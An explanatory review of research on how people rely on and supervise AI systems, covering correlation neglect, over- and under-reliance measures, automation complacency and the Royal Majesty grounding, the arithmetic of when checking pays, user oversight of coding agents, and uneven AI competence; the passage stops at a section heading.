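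Knowing a system's average accuracy is not enough when the system is better than its user at some things and worse at others. It is enough when the system is worse than she is on every kind of case, because she should then always ignore it, and a low average is sufficient reason to do so. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to detect lies in written transcripts with help from an AI system that was right 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, depending on the group. Telling them the system's accuracy helped when it was a poor adviser.

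### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a person who knows exactly how likely a system is to be right in each case can err when combining its answer with her own opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who does not realise that an AI system has already accounted for key test results.

Suppose the physician first thinks a disease is as likely as not. A blood test favours the disease by 4 to 1, but something she notices during the examination counts against it by 6 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 6, a probability of 40 percent, so she leans against the diagnosis. An AI system that has seen only the blood test then reports odds of 4 to 1 in favour. If she treats this report as an independent second opinion, she counts the blood test twice. Her odds become 16 to 6, or 73 percent, and she now leans towards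 the diagnosis without any new evidence.

This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues built a model of it, which Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, developed further. In the model, a worker and an AI system each see some of the available clues to a yes-or-no question. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI system's clues that the worker already has. Each of them sums up the evidence as a number, positive if it favours yes and negative if it favours no. Call the worker's number h and the AI system's number a. A worker who neglects the overlap answers yes if

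h + βa > 0

Here β is the weight the worker gives the AI system's evidence. Kong and colleagues call it trust, but it is closer to reliance because it is a weight in a decision. A β of 1 gives the evidence full weight, and a smaller β discounts it. The worker in the model knows exactly how capable the AI system is, but she still goes wrong because she doesn't know how much of its evidence she already has.

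Capability in the model depends on how many clues someone has and how informative each one is. Write H for the worker's capability and A for the AI system's. Kong and colleagues show that seeing the AI system's answer makes a neglectful worker less accurate than she would be alone when two conditions hold:

λ > 1 − β/2 and A < H(β + 2λ − 2)/β

When β is 1, the AI system makes the worker worse if the overlap, λ, is more than half and the system's capability is less than 2λ − 1 times hers. For example, if she already has 90 percent of the system's clues, it makes her worse whenever its capability is below 80 percent of hers.

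In the same model, improving the AI system can make the worker less accurate. With β at 1, her accuracy falls as the system improves until A reaches (2λ − 1)/(2λ + 1) times H, and rises after that. At 90 percent overlap, the turning point comes when the system has about 29 percent of her capability. Until then, each improvement mostly gives her more evidence to count twice. The harm is small and comes from weak systems that largely repeat what she knows. A worker who is right 76.0 percent of the time alone would be right 75.1 percent of the time at the worst point. A strong system helps her, but she may do worse with it than it would do alone. At 90 percent overlap, this happens once the system is only about 7 percent more capable than she is.

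Discounting the AI system's evidence protects a worker who neglects overlap. With β at 0.5, a weak system harms her only if the overlap exceeds 75 percent. Persuading her to give the system the full weight its accuracy warrants could therefore make her decisions worse. A better remedy is to reduce the overlap. Alex Moehring, whose research with radiologists is among the evidence for correlation neglect, suggests in a piece from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers train AI tools to focus on information people are not already using.

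Kong and colleagues tested the model on *ChatBench*, a dataset that Chang, Anderson and Hofman released in 2025. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. The test used 2,199 cases in which participants had given their own answer before seeing the language model's. Their accuracy rose from 61.2 percent to 82.4 percent with the language models' help.

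People could still have gained more from the better model, GPT-4o, which alone was right 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for the people using it. With Llama, people scored 79.5 percent and the model alone 78.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kong and colleagues estimated β at 0.285, meaning that people gave the models' evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was only 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. At that level of trust, a weak model could harm even a worker who ignored overlap completely only if the overlap reached about 86 percent, and the data rule out that people ignored it completely. The harm described by the theoretical model therefore remains only a possibility here, and the problem in practice was under-reliance.

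The estimate of β may exaggerate how much people distrusted the models. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of a model's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and recording how often it was right, but participants saw only one conversation. Some of the apparent distrust could be a lack of resolution, meaning that participants couldn't tell which questions the model was good at.

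A simulation by Kong and colleagues suggests that information about the particular answer is useful. The simulated rule settled disagreements between a person and a model by selecting the answer more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the model's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it selected the model's answer in 92 percent of disagreements, compared with 70 percent for real participants, and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent. With Llama, the rule's accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the participants'. Kong and colleagues think this is because participants could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule did not take into account.

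### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers need two rates to tell whether people rely on a system appropriately. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. In the 1,000-case example, a user who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100 percent and an under-reliance rate of zero. If she does the unusual cases herself, she accepts 18 of the 78 wrong outputs, or 23 percent, and rejects 40 of the 922 correct ones, or 4 percent. Either rate alone would mislead, because a user can bring over-reliance down to zero by rejecting everything and under-reliance down to zero by accepting everything.

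How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. If a system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one user might accept 72 of its correct answers and 8 of its wrong ones, while another accepts 60 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 80 percent of the time, but the first user's final answers are right 84 percent of the time and the second's 60 percent, because the second user rejects only correct answers.

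Agreement also doesn't show whether a person relied on the system if she would have given the same answer without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo and colleagues, therefore counts reliance only where the person's own answer and the system's differ. It also distinguishes between the loss from relying on a system too much or too little overall and the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. In the earlier example, a user who accepted 900 answers chosen at random would rely on the system as often as the best user. She would get about 914 cases right, 48 fewer than the best user and 8 fewer than someone who accepted everything.

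Few researchers have measured reliance this carefully. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis, found 22 studies among 729 search results that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. It excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the AI system's answer. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

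Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to find out which outputs were wrong. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examines New York's rules and guidance on AI in legal work. Under a model rule that judges in the state may adopt, people who file documents should understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review its output carefully. Williams argues that the evidence they need does not exist. Studies have measured how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case is real, but if the tool has left out an important precedent, she can discover that only by redoing the research.

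### What trust questionnaires leave out

Questionnaires are a much easier way to study trust, and their scores are informative. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested a 12-question trust scale and a three-question version on AI systems. Scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and both predicted whether people intended to rely on it. The two versions gave similar results, which supports using the shorter one but is little evidence that scales built from different questions would agree. The two measures of trust in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, for example, agreed only partly. Many researchers write their own questions, sometimes only one, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured somewhat different things.

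Even a good questionnaire cannot show whether someone relies on a system appropriately. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, appropriate reliance depends on whether the person's trust changes with evidence about the system and whether their actions suit the risk of the task.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not solve the problem. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked people because the researchers had not measured how well the systems performed, and it acknowledges that assessing calibration directly would need independent evidence of performance. Someone who overtrusts a system believes it is better than it is, so she will probably believe that her trust is about right.

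People whose trust closely matches a system's real accuracy may not work with it much better than others do. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, studied people using an automated aid whose reliability changed over time. How well their trust was calibrated was only minimally associated with how well they did the task or noticed the aid's failures.

The example of the 1,000 cases suggests why. The user is right 84.5 percent of the time on her own, so if she knows only averages, she will accept every answer whether she expects the system to be right 86, 92 or 99 percent of the time. These expectations differ a good deal in calibration, but all three lead to 922 correct answers overall and 60 accepted errors in the unusual cases.

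## Why do people check a system less when it has worked well?

People who rely on a system tend to watch it less closely once it has performed consistently, and they then miss failures they could easily have seen. Researchers call this complacency when someone monitors a system less than its risk of failure warrants. Checking a dependable machine less often than a poor one isn't necessarily complacent, since the person may have better uses for her time.

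*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automatic routine that detected system malfunctions but missed some, which they had to catch themselves. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, while for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine had missed.

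Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so steady performance may be enough to make people check less, even when it is poor. A system that behaves the same way for 20 minutes gives people little reason to expect a change.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Participants then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They evidently could recognize failures, and they missed them only when they also had to handle tracking and fuel management.

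Later experiments tested rarer failures and more reliable systems. When Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session, fewer people noticed the failure if it came late. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored a highly reliable system less well as its reliability rose and as their trust increased. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

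### Attention and automation bias

The same review connects complacency to automation bias, which means following an automated aid instead of checking other available information. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid has not alerted her, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no warning light has come on. In an error of commission, she acts on wrong advice from the aid, as when she shuts down a healthy engine because its fire warning light has come on.

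Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias largely by attention. People have a limited amount of it and must divide it among their tasks. An automated task that has gone smoothly seems to need little, and if nothing bad happens when a person looks away, she has no reason to look back sooner next time. She may also look at a display without taking in what it shows. If this account is right, telling people to be careful should do little good, and the review does conclude that neither instructions nor training prevent automation bias. (Whether a better understanding of the system helps is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

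The review also found automation bias in teams. A second person offers little protection if both people get their information from the same machine.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. It ran aground near Nantucket the next evening, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

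The ship's GPS receiver normally calculated its position from satellite signals. When it lost the signals, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from an earlier one using the ship's speed and heading. Wind and current can push a ship away from that estimate. Lee and See put the ship's time off course at 24 hours, but judging by an automatic log on the bridge, the receiver seems to have stopped using satellites little more than an hour after departure, some 33 hours before the grounding. From then on the log printed courses of 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336.

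The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch, and with two abbreviations on a display three inches high. It could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers testified that they knew what the abbreviations meant but had not seen them.

As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, the two positions could agree while the ship drifted away from both.

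The officers still plotted the ship's position every hour, and the master came to the bridge several times to check the chart and the radar map. But the plotted positions and the ship's position on the map both came from the GPS, so these checks could not have revealed the error however often the officers repeated them.

Other equipment could have revealed the GPS error. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the error, which would have been about 14 miles by 17:00 if the ship had drifted steadily. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, did not use Loran-C to check the GPS. The crew normally set the depth sounder's alarm to go off when there was less than three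 metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, as it would be in port.

The crew made errors of both kinds that night. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target at the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lane. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. He made an error of commission by accepting a wrong identification because it fitted the GPS position. Later, lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights, and blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did nothing, which was an error of omission. He also falsely told the master that he had seen the next buoy, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

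The crew's experience may have made the failure harder to suspect. When they had seen the GPS lose its signal before, the radar map had jumped about, an alarm had usually sounded, and the trouble had generally passed within minutes. They could reasonably have concluded that a GPS failure would be obvious, but this time the map stayed steady.

The laboratory experiments explain only part of this. The NTSB report describes good visibility and moderate winds, and mentions no emergency that competed for the officers' attention. Automation bias fits better than distraction, since the officers kept receiving evidence from other people and interpreted it to match the GPS. The NTSB blamed over-reliance, but also poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to respond to signs that the ship was off course. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual of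 a point at which "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and had suggested automating the supervision as well.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Neville Moray, who worked on the pasteurisation studies, objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Suppose a malfunction shows on the screen for 10 seconds, and an operator's other duties let her glance at it only once every 20 seconds. She will miss half the malfunctions however well she divides her time. To prove she was complacent, researchers would have to show that she looked less often than an ideal monitor would have in her place. In the 1993 experiment, people with variable automation caught more failures while doing the same other tasks, so closer monitoring was possible. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how it affected their tracking and fuel management, and on how much a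 missed malfunction mattered.

The comparison can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output gets through, and c the cost of checking it. If a check catches every error, it is worth making when

p × L > c

The rule gives a second explanation of why people monitored so well when they had nothing else to do. Looking at the gauges took no time from another task, so c was close to zero and even a small chance of failure made checking worthwhile.

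Suppose a programmer needs one minute to check a suggestion from her coding assistant, and would lose 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, to an error she let through. She should check whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1 percent. If she has checked 300 suggestions and found them all correct, she may feel that she has checked enough.

However, 300 successes are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. If each of the assistant's outputs fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for 300 successes at different failure rates.

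| True failure rate | Chance of 300 successes in a row | Expected loss per unchecked suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 1 minute |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 4.9% | 10 minutes |
| 2% | 0.2% | 20 minutes |

An assistant that fails 1 percent of the time would still succeed 300 times in a row about once in twenty tries. Statisticians commonly use one in twenty as the cutoff for attributing a result to chance, so by that standard 300 straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. The general formula, known as the rule of three, comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives a p of approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The programmer would need about 3,000 straight successes to lower the limit to 0.1 percent.

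The true failure rate may be far below this limit. To decide whether to keep checking, she needs an expected rate, which depends on what she believed before she started. If she thought every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, the expected rate after n successes is 1/(n + 2). After 300 successes this is 0.33 percent, so she loses 3.3 minutes on average by accepting a suggestion unchecked, while a check takes one minute. She should keep checking until she has seen about 1,000 successes. This starting belief is pessimistic for a product that many people have already tested, and someone with good independent evidence could stop earlier. If an error wasted only 100 minutes, she could have stopped after about 100 successes, even with the pessimistic starting belief. A decline in checking that is reckless for one task can therefore be sensible for another.

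### When a good record means little

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones. If all 300 suggestions were for routine functions, we can learn almost nothing from them about how often the assistant fails at encryption. On the *Royal Majesty*, three years of accurate satellite positions were no evidence that the system would be accurate without satellite data.

The rule also assumes that the programmer would have noticed a failure. If she only glances at each suggestion and notices one error in ten, a run of 300 apparent successes rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent, ten times the previous limit. If she stops looking altogether, even thousands of apparent successes are no evidence that the assistant works.

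So a check is more useful than the rule p × L > c implies. Besides catching an error in the current output, it provides evidence for deciding whether to check the next one. A person who can't check everything could still check one output in ten, chosen at random. After 3,000 outputs she would have checked 300, and she might also notice if the system changed.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "calibration debt" to mean the growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence supports. They argue that satisfactory use can increase reliance faster than is warranted, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Their paper offers this as a hypothesis and has no new data, but the arithmetic above supports it. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent, about three in four users will get 300 outputs without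 a failure, and so will not have learned from experience what a failure looks like.

### Better advice, less effort

If people follow something like the checking rule, they should put less effort into supervising a better system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide who was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematical ability. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

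Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI system that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time, and they knew how accurate their system was. They first assessed four applications without help and eight with the system's recommendations, and received feedback on all twelve. They then assessed the remaining 32 without being told whether they were right.

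Recruiters with the 75 percent system spent more time on each application than those with the 85 percent system, and followed its recommendations less often. They also opened more sections of each application, though that difference was less clear. They were more accurate on average, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the count of right and wrong decisions. The evidence that better advice reduced effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced accuracy.

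Even the difference in accuracy might not be due to effort. Different programmers had written the two systems, so the weaker one may have made mistakes that were easier to spot. Recruiters with the perfect system outperformed everyone else, although they sometimes overruled it, so the result does not mean that people do best with bad advice.

Most of the weaker system's benefit came from more experienced recruiters. They tended to rely on their own judgement, which helped when the system was often wrong but hurt when it was always right. This fits the earlier suggestion about the radiologists, that people with firm opinions may under-use a system that novices over-use.

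Dell'Acqua's mathematical model is a form of the checking rule. In the model, a recruiter can either follow the machine or make an effort that is certain to find the right answer. The effort lowers her payoff by C and a wrong answer lowers it by 1, so she investigates only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds C. If C is 0.1 and the machine is no better than a coin toss, she investigates every application and gets them all right. She investigates none if the machine is right in 95 percent of cases and equally convincing in all of them, and she then gets 95 percent right. The better machine makes her decisions less accurate but raises her average payoff from 0.90 to 0.95.

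If a bad hire hurts the company far more than the recruiter, the company would want her to check the system even when checking isn't worth her while. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore be a sensible response to a loss that falls mostly on someone else. Making a recruiter's trust more accurate would not change that, though a larger bonus might.

### How people supervise coding agents

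AI agents, which carry out a series of actions rather than giving a single answer, pose the same problem on a larger scale. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. At the start of 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that users pass 40 percent at roughly 750 sessions. This increase may not be complacency, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5 percent for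 users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action in advance to intervening when something goes wrong.

Interruptions may increase partly because experienced users more often let the agent act without approval. A user who approves each action herself can stop the agent by refusing one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. If sessions in both settings had equal numbers of turns, the change of setting could explain the whole increase only if users interrupted 21 percent of turns with automatic approval and 1 percent without it. The real difference is unlikely to be that large, so experienced users probably interrupt more often than new users in at least one of the settings. The two groups may also contain different kinds of people, since programmers who dislike the agent will not stay for 750 sessions.

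The data cannot include mistakes that nobody noticed, so more interruptions do not show that users catch most of the agent's mistakes. Fewer interventions do not show that users have become careless, because under the checking rule users should supervise less when p falls. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

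A later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined knowledge of the task rather than experience with the tool. Each instruction from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, while one from an expert set off about twelve. By the strictest measure, 15 percent of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate expertise. Delegating more work per instruction was therefore associated with better results. But the study can't show that experts succeeded because they supervised well, since good supervision counted toward the expertise rating. A language model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by what the user asked the agent to verify and whether the user corrected it.

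These studies record what users did, but not whether they would have caught a serious error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled experiment that tested this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and at some point in each session replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

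This is close to the 1993 result, with a long run of harmless requests in place of a steady automatic routine. There are reasons for caution. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so L was low for them. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. And Anthropic published the results to support a new default, in which an automatic check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user.

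According to the same announcement, people approve 97 percent of requests in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence, since a careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe. The planted commands are much better evidence, because users should have rejected all of them.

A check that catches only some errors changes the checking rule. If it catches a share d of them, it is worth making when

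d × p × L > c

If the chance of an error is 0.1 percent, a perfect check is worthwhile when the loss from an error is more than 1,000 times the burden of checking. If the check catches only 13.6 percent of errors, the loss must be more than about 7,400 times that burden, and if it catches 5 percent, more than 20,000 times. Clicking "approve" takes less effort than a proper review, but by the fiftieth request it may protect the user very little.

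Experienced users thus monitor individual actions less, but they may lose little by no longer approving each one. The benefit depends on whether they use the time to watch for something more important. Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps, since they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic says that users tend to want to exercise judgement most on the overall strategy. But a person can reject a plan because she prefers a different design, without looking for hidden faults, and a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command later.

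Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default, much as the manufacturer of the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had proposed for ships. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 89 percent of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. A user who no longer sees each command before it runs may count the 11 percent it missed as successes.

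## Why do people expect success at one task to carry over to another?

A programmer whose coding assistant has written hundreds of routine functions well may let it design an encryption scheme, even though none of those functions involved encryption. Nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task before using it, so people have to guess how it will do on new tasks from how it did on old ones. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a language model can foster "an illusion of universal competence" because it will attempt almost anything.

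When people make such guesses about each other, they are often right. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, set out the reasoning, which also underlies standardised tests. Each person has one level of ability in a subject, each question has one level of difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A single answer can then be good evidence about many others. Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong at mathematics and half are weak, with these chances of answering two test questions correctly:

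| | Strong applicant | Weak applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 98% | 80% |
| Hard question | 60% | 10% |

An applicant who gets the hard question right is six times as likely to be strong as weak. One who gets the easy question wrong is ten times as likely to be weak as strong, because weak applicants fail it 20 percent of the time and strong ones 2 percent. An employer learns much less from a right answer to the easy question or a wrong answer to the hard one.

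Judging people this way works because those who can solve hard problems in a subject have usually mastered the easy ones first. People also know roughly where human abilities stop, so they don't expect a good tax lawyer to be a good cook. They have much less experience of which abilities go together in an AI system.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 questions from international school mathematics tests. It got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for adults recruited online, but it failed about a fifth of both the questions people found easy and those they found hard. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would answer questions correctly, and 222 to predict the same for another person. For each 10-point increase in the share of people who failed a question, participants thought another person was 6.5 points less likely to get it right,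 and ChatGPT 3.2 points less likely. The correct figure for ChatGPT was close to zero, so participants had allowed for some difference between the machine and a person, but not enough. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one.

### All or nothing

Someone who thinks an AI system has a single level of ability will tend to use it for everything or for nothing. If it does better than people on hard questions, they would conclude that it has more ability and should also do better on easy ones. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants repeatedly choose between a person and an AI system. People got 78 percent of the easy questions and 23 percent of the hard ones right, while the AI system got 66 percent of each. After 60 choices, each followed by its result, participants made a final choice covering ten questions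 of each kind.

The best policy was to use the AI system only for the hard questions, which would give an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. When the experimenters presented the system as human-like, 34 percent of participants used it for every question, compared with 15 percent when they presented it as an anonymous "black box", so the mistake seems to come partly from thinking of the system as a person. Using the system for every question would lower the average only slightly, to 13.2, while using people for every question would lower it to 10.1.

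The same reasoning can make people reject a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some mistakes made by a parenting chatbot. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were more understandable. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Forty-nine percent of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a link to articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the strange ones. A human adviser who made such strange mistakes would probably be incompetent, but this chatbot usually gave useful answers.

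People also expect an AI system's abilities to be more alike than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched the AI systems' scores to the people's in each topic, but participants expected the AI systems' scores to be more closely related across topics than people's, even after seeing the actual scores. Those paired with a low-scoring AI system lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, although on average they had initially underestimated it at video games and mathematics. They learned some of its strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates stayed too close to its overall average.

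Expectations also carry over between tasks that have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The experimenters scripted it to be right 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time respectively, and participants learned the correct answer after each of ten rounds per task. Participants whose opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher.

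Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. A user who knows nothing else about an assistant can reasonably treat success at one task as weak evidence of success at another, since the same company built it to do both. The larger problem is that people were slow to correct their initial impressions. Within each task, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Those beliefs also strongly predicted whether they let the assistant answer.

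### How uneven are AI systems?

Researchers call an AI system jagged if it does well at some tasks that people find hard and badly at others that they find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that people are uneven too. They therefore count a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. This definition is useful here because users already know the human pattern.

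To measure jaggedness, Morris and colleagues express each of a model's scores as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and then take the standard deviation of those numbers. A result of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people at everything. They illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests:

| Model | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness |
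|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model performed more evenly across tasks, mostly because it had caught up on visual puzzles. But it also scored 14.25 out of 15 on the mathematics test, which left it almost no room to improve there. A test on which most models score near the maximum can make their abilities look more even than they are.

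A person of average ability at both tests could have safely assumed that Gemini 3 Pro was good at everything, since it was above average at both. Uneven ability does the most damage when a system is worse at some tasks than its user would be alone. As systems improve, fewer users will outperform them on any given task, although experts may do so for longer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in many subjects but still failed at some basic tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a report that robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks while AI agents' scores on software tests rose sharply. That gap is wide, but few people would expect a robot to fold laundry well because a chatbot writes good code.

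People are more likely to be misled when an AI system performs differently on tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the losses came when consultants misjudged whether the AI system could do a task well.

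A system may do an advanced task without having reliably learned the basic one it depends on. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment with a neural network on an artificial two-layer task, in which the second layer used results from the first. Learning the second layer gave the network only a patchy version of the first, and these gaps explained part of its uneven performance on the second. A student who learned the material in order would be less likely to have such gaps.

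### A better model that does worse

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, worked out how people's guesses about a model affect its results in use. They call the way people extend what they have seen a model do to other questions the "human generalization function", written b(x | x′, f). After a person has seen model f's answer to question x′, this function gives her belief, between 0 and 1, that f will answer question x correctly.

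Developers usually test models on a fixed set of questions. Let p(x) be the weight that the test gives to question x, and let t(x, f) be 1 if model f answers it correctly and 0 if not. The model's score is the sum over all questions:

Σ p(x) t(x, f)

In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. The fixed weight p(x) becomes h(x | f), the share of the model's work that question x makes up, and the score becomes:

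Σ h(x | f) t(x, f)

If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and possibly more, it can never score lower than the other on a fixed test. It can still perform worse in use, because people may give the two models different questions.

Vafa and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Both models can do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, which deals with several changing quantities at once, but not single-variable calculus. Students learn single-variable calculus first, so a user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do all three. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are:

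| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model is less accurate in use, but it also gives twice as many right answers. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses w points, the weaker model scores 100 and the stronger one scores 200 − 100w. The stronger model is better as long as a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. That may well be true for homework practice, but it certainly isn't for calculating drug doses.

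This comparison leaves out the questions the user answers herself. With the weaker model, she still has 200 calculus questions to do. If she gets a share s of them right, she ends up with 100 + 200s right answers, compared with 200 if she gives every question to the stronger model. So if she can do more than half the calculus correctly, using the stronger model saves her work but gives her fewer right answers, even if wrong answers carry no extra penalty.

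Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good as the other on every question, unless the better model is always right or the weaker one always wrong. They imagine a user who gives the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. No real user would choose so badly, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

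### What people infer from one answer

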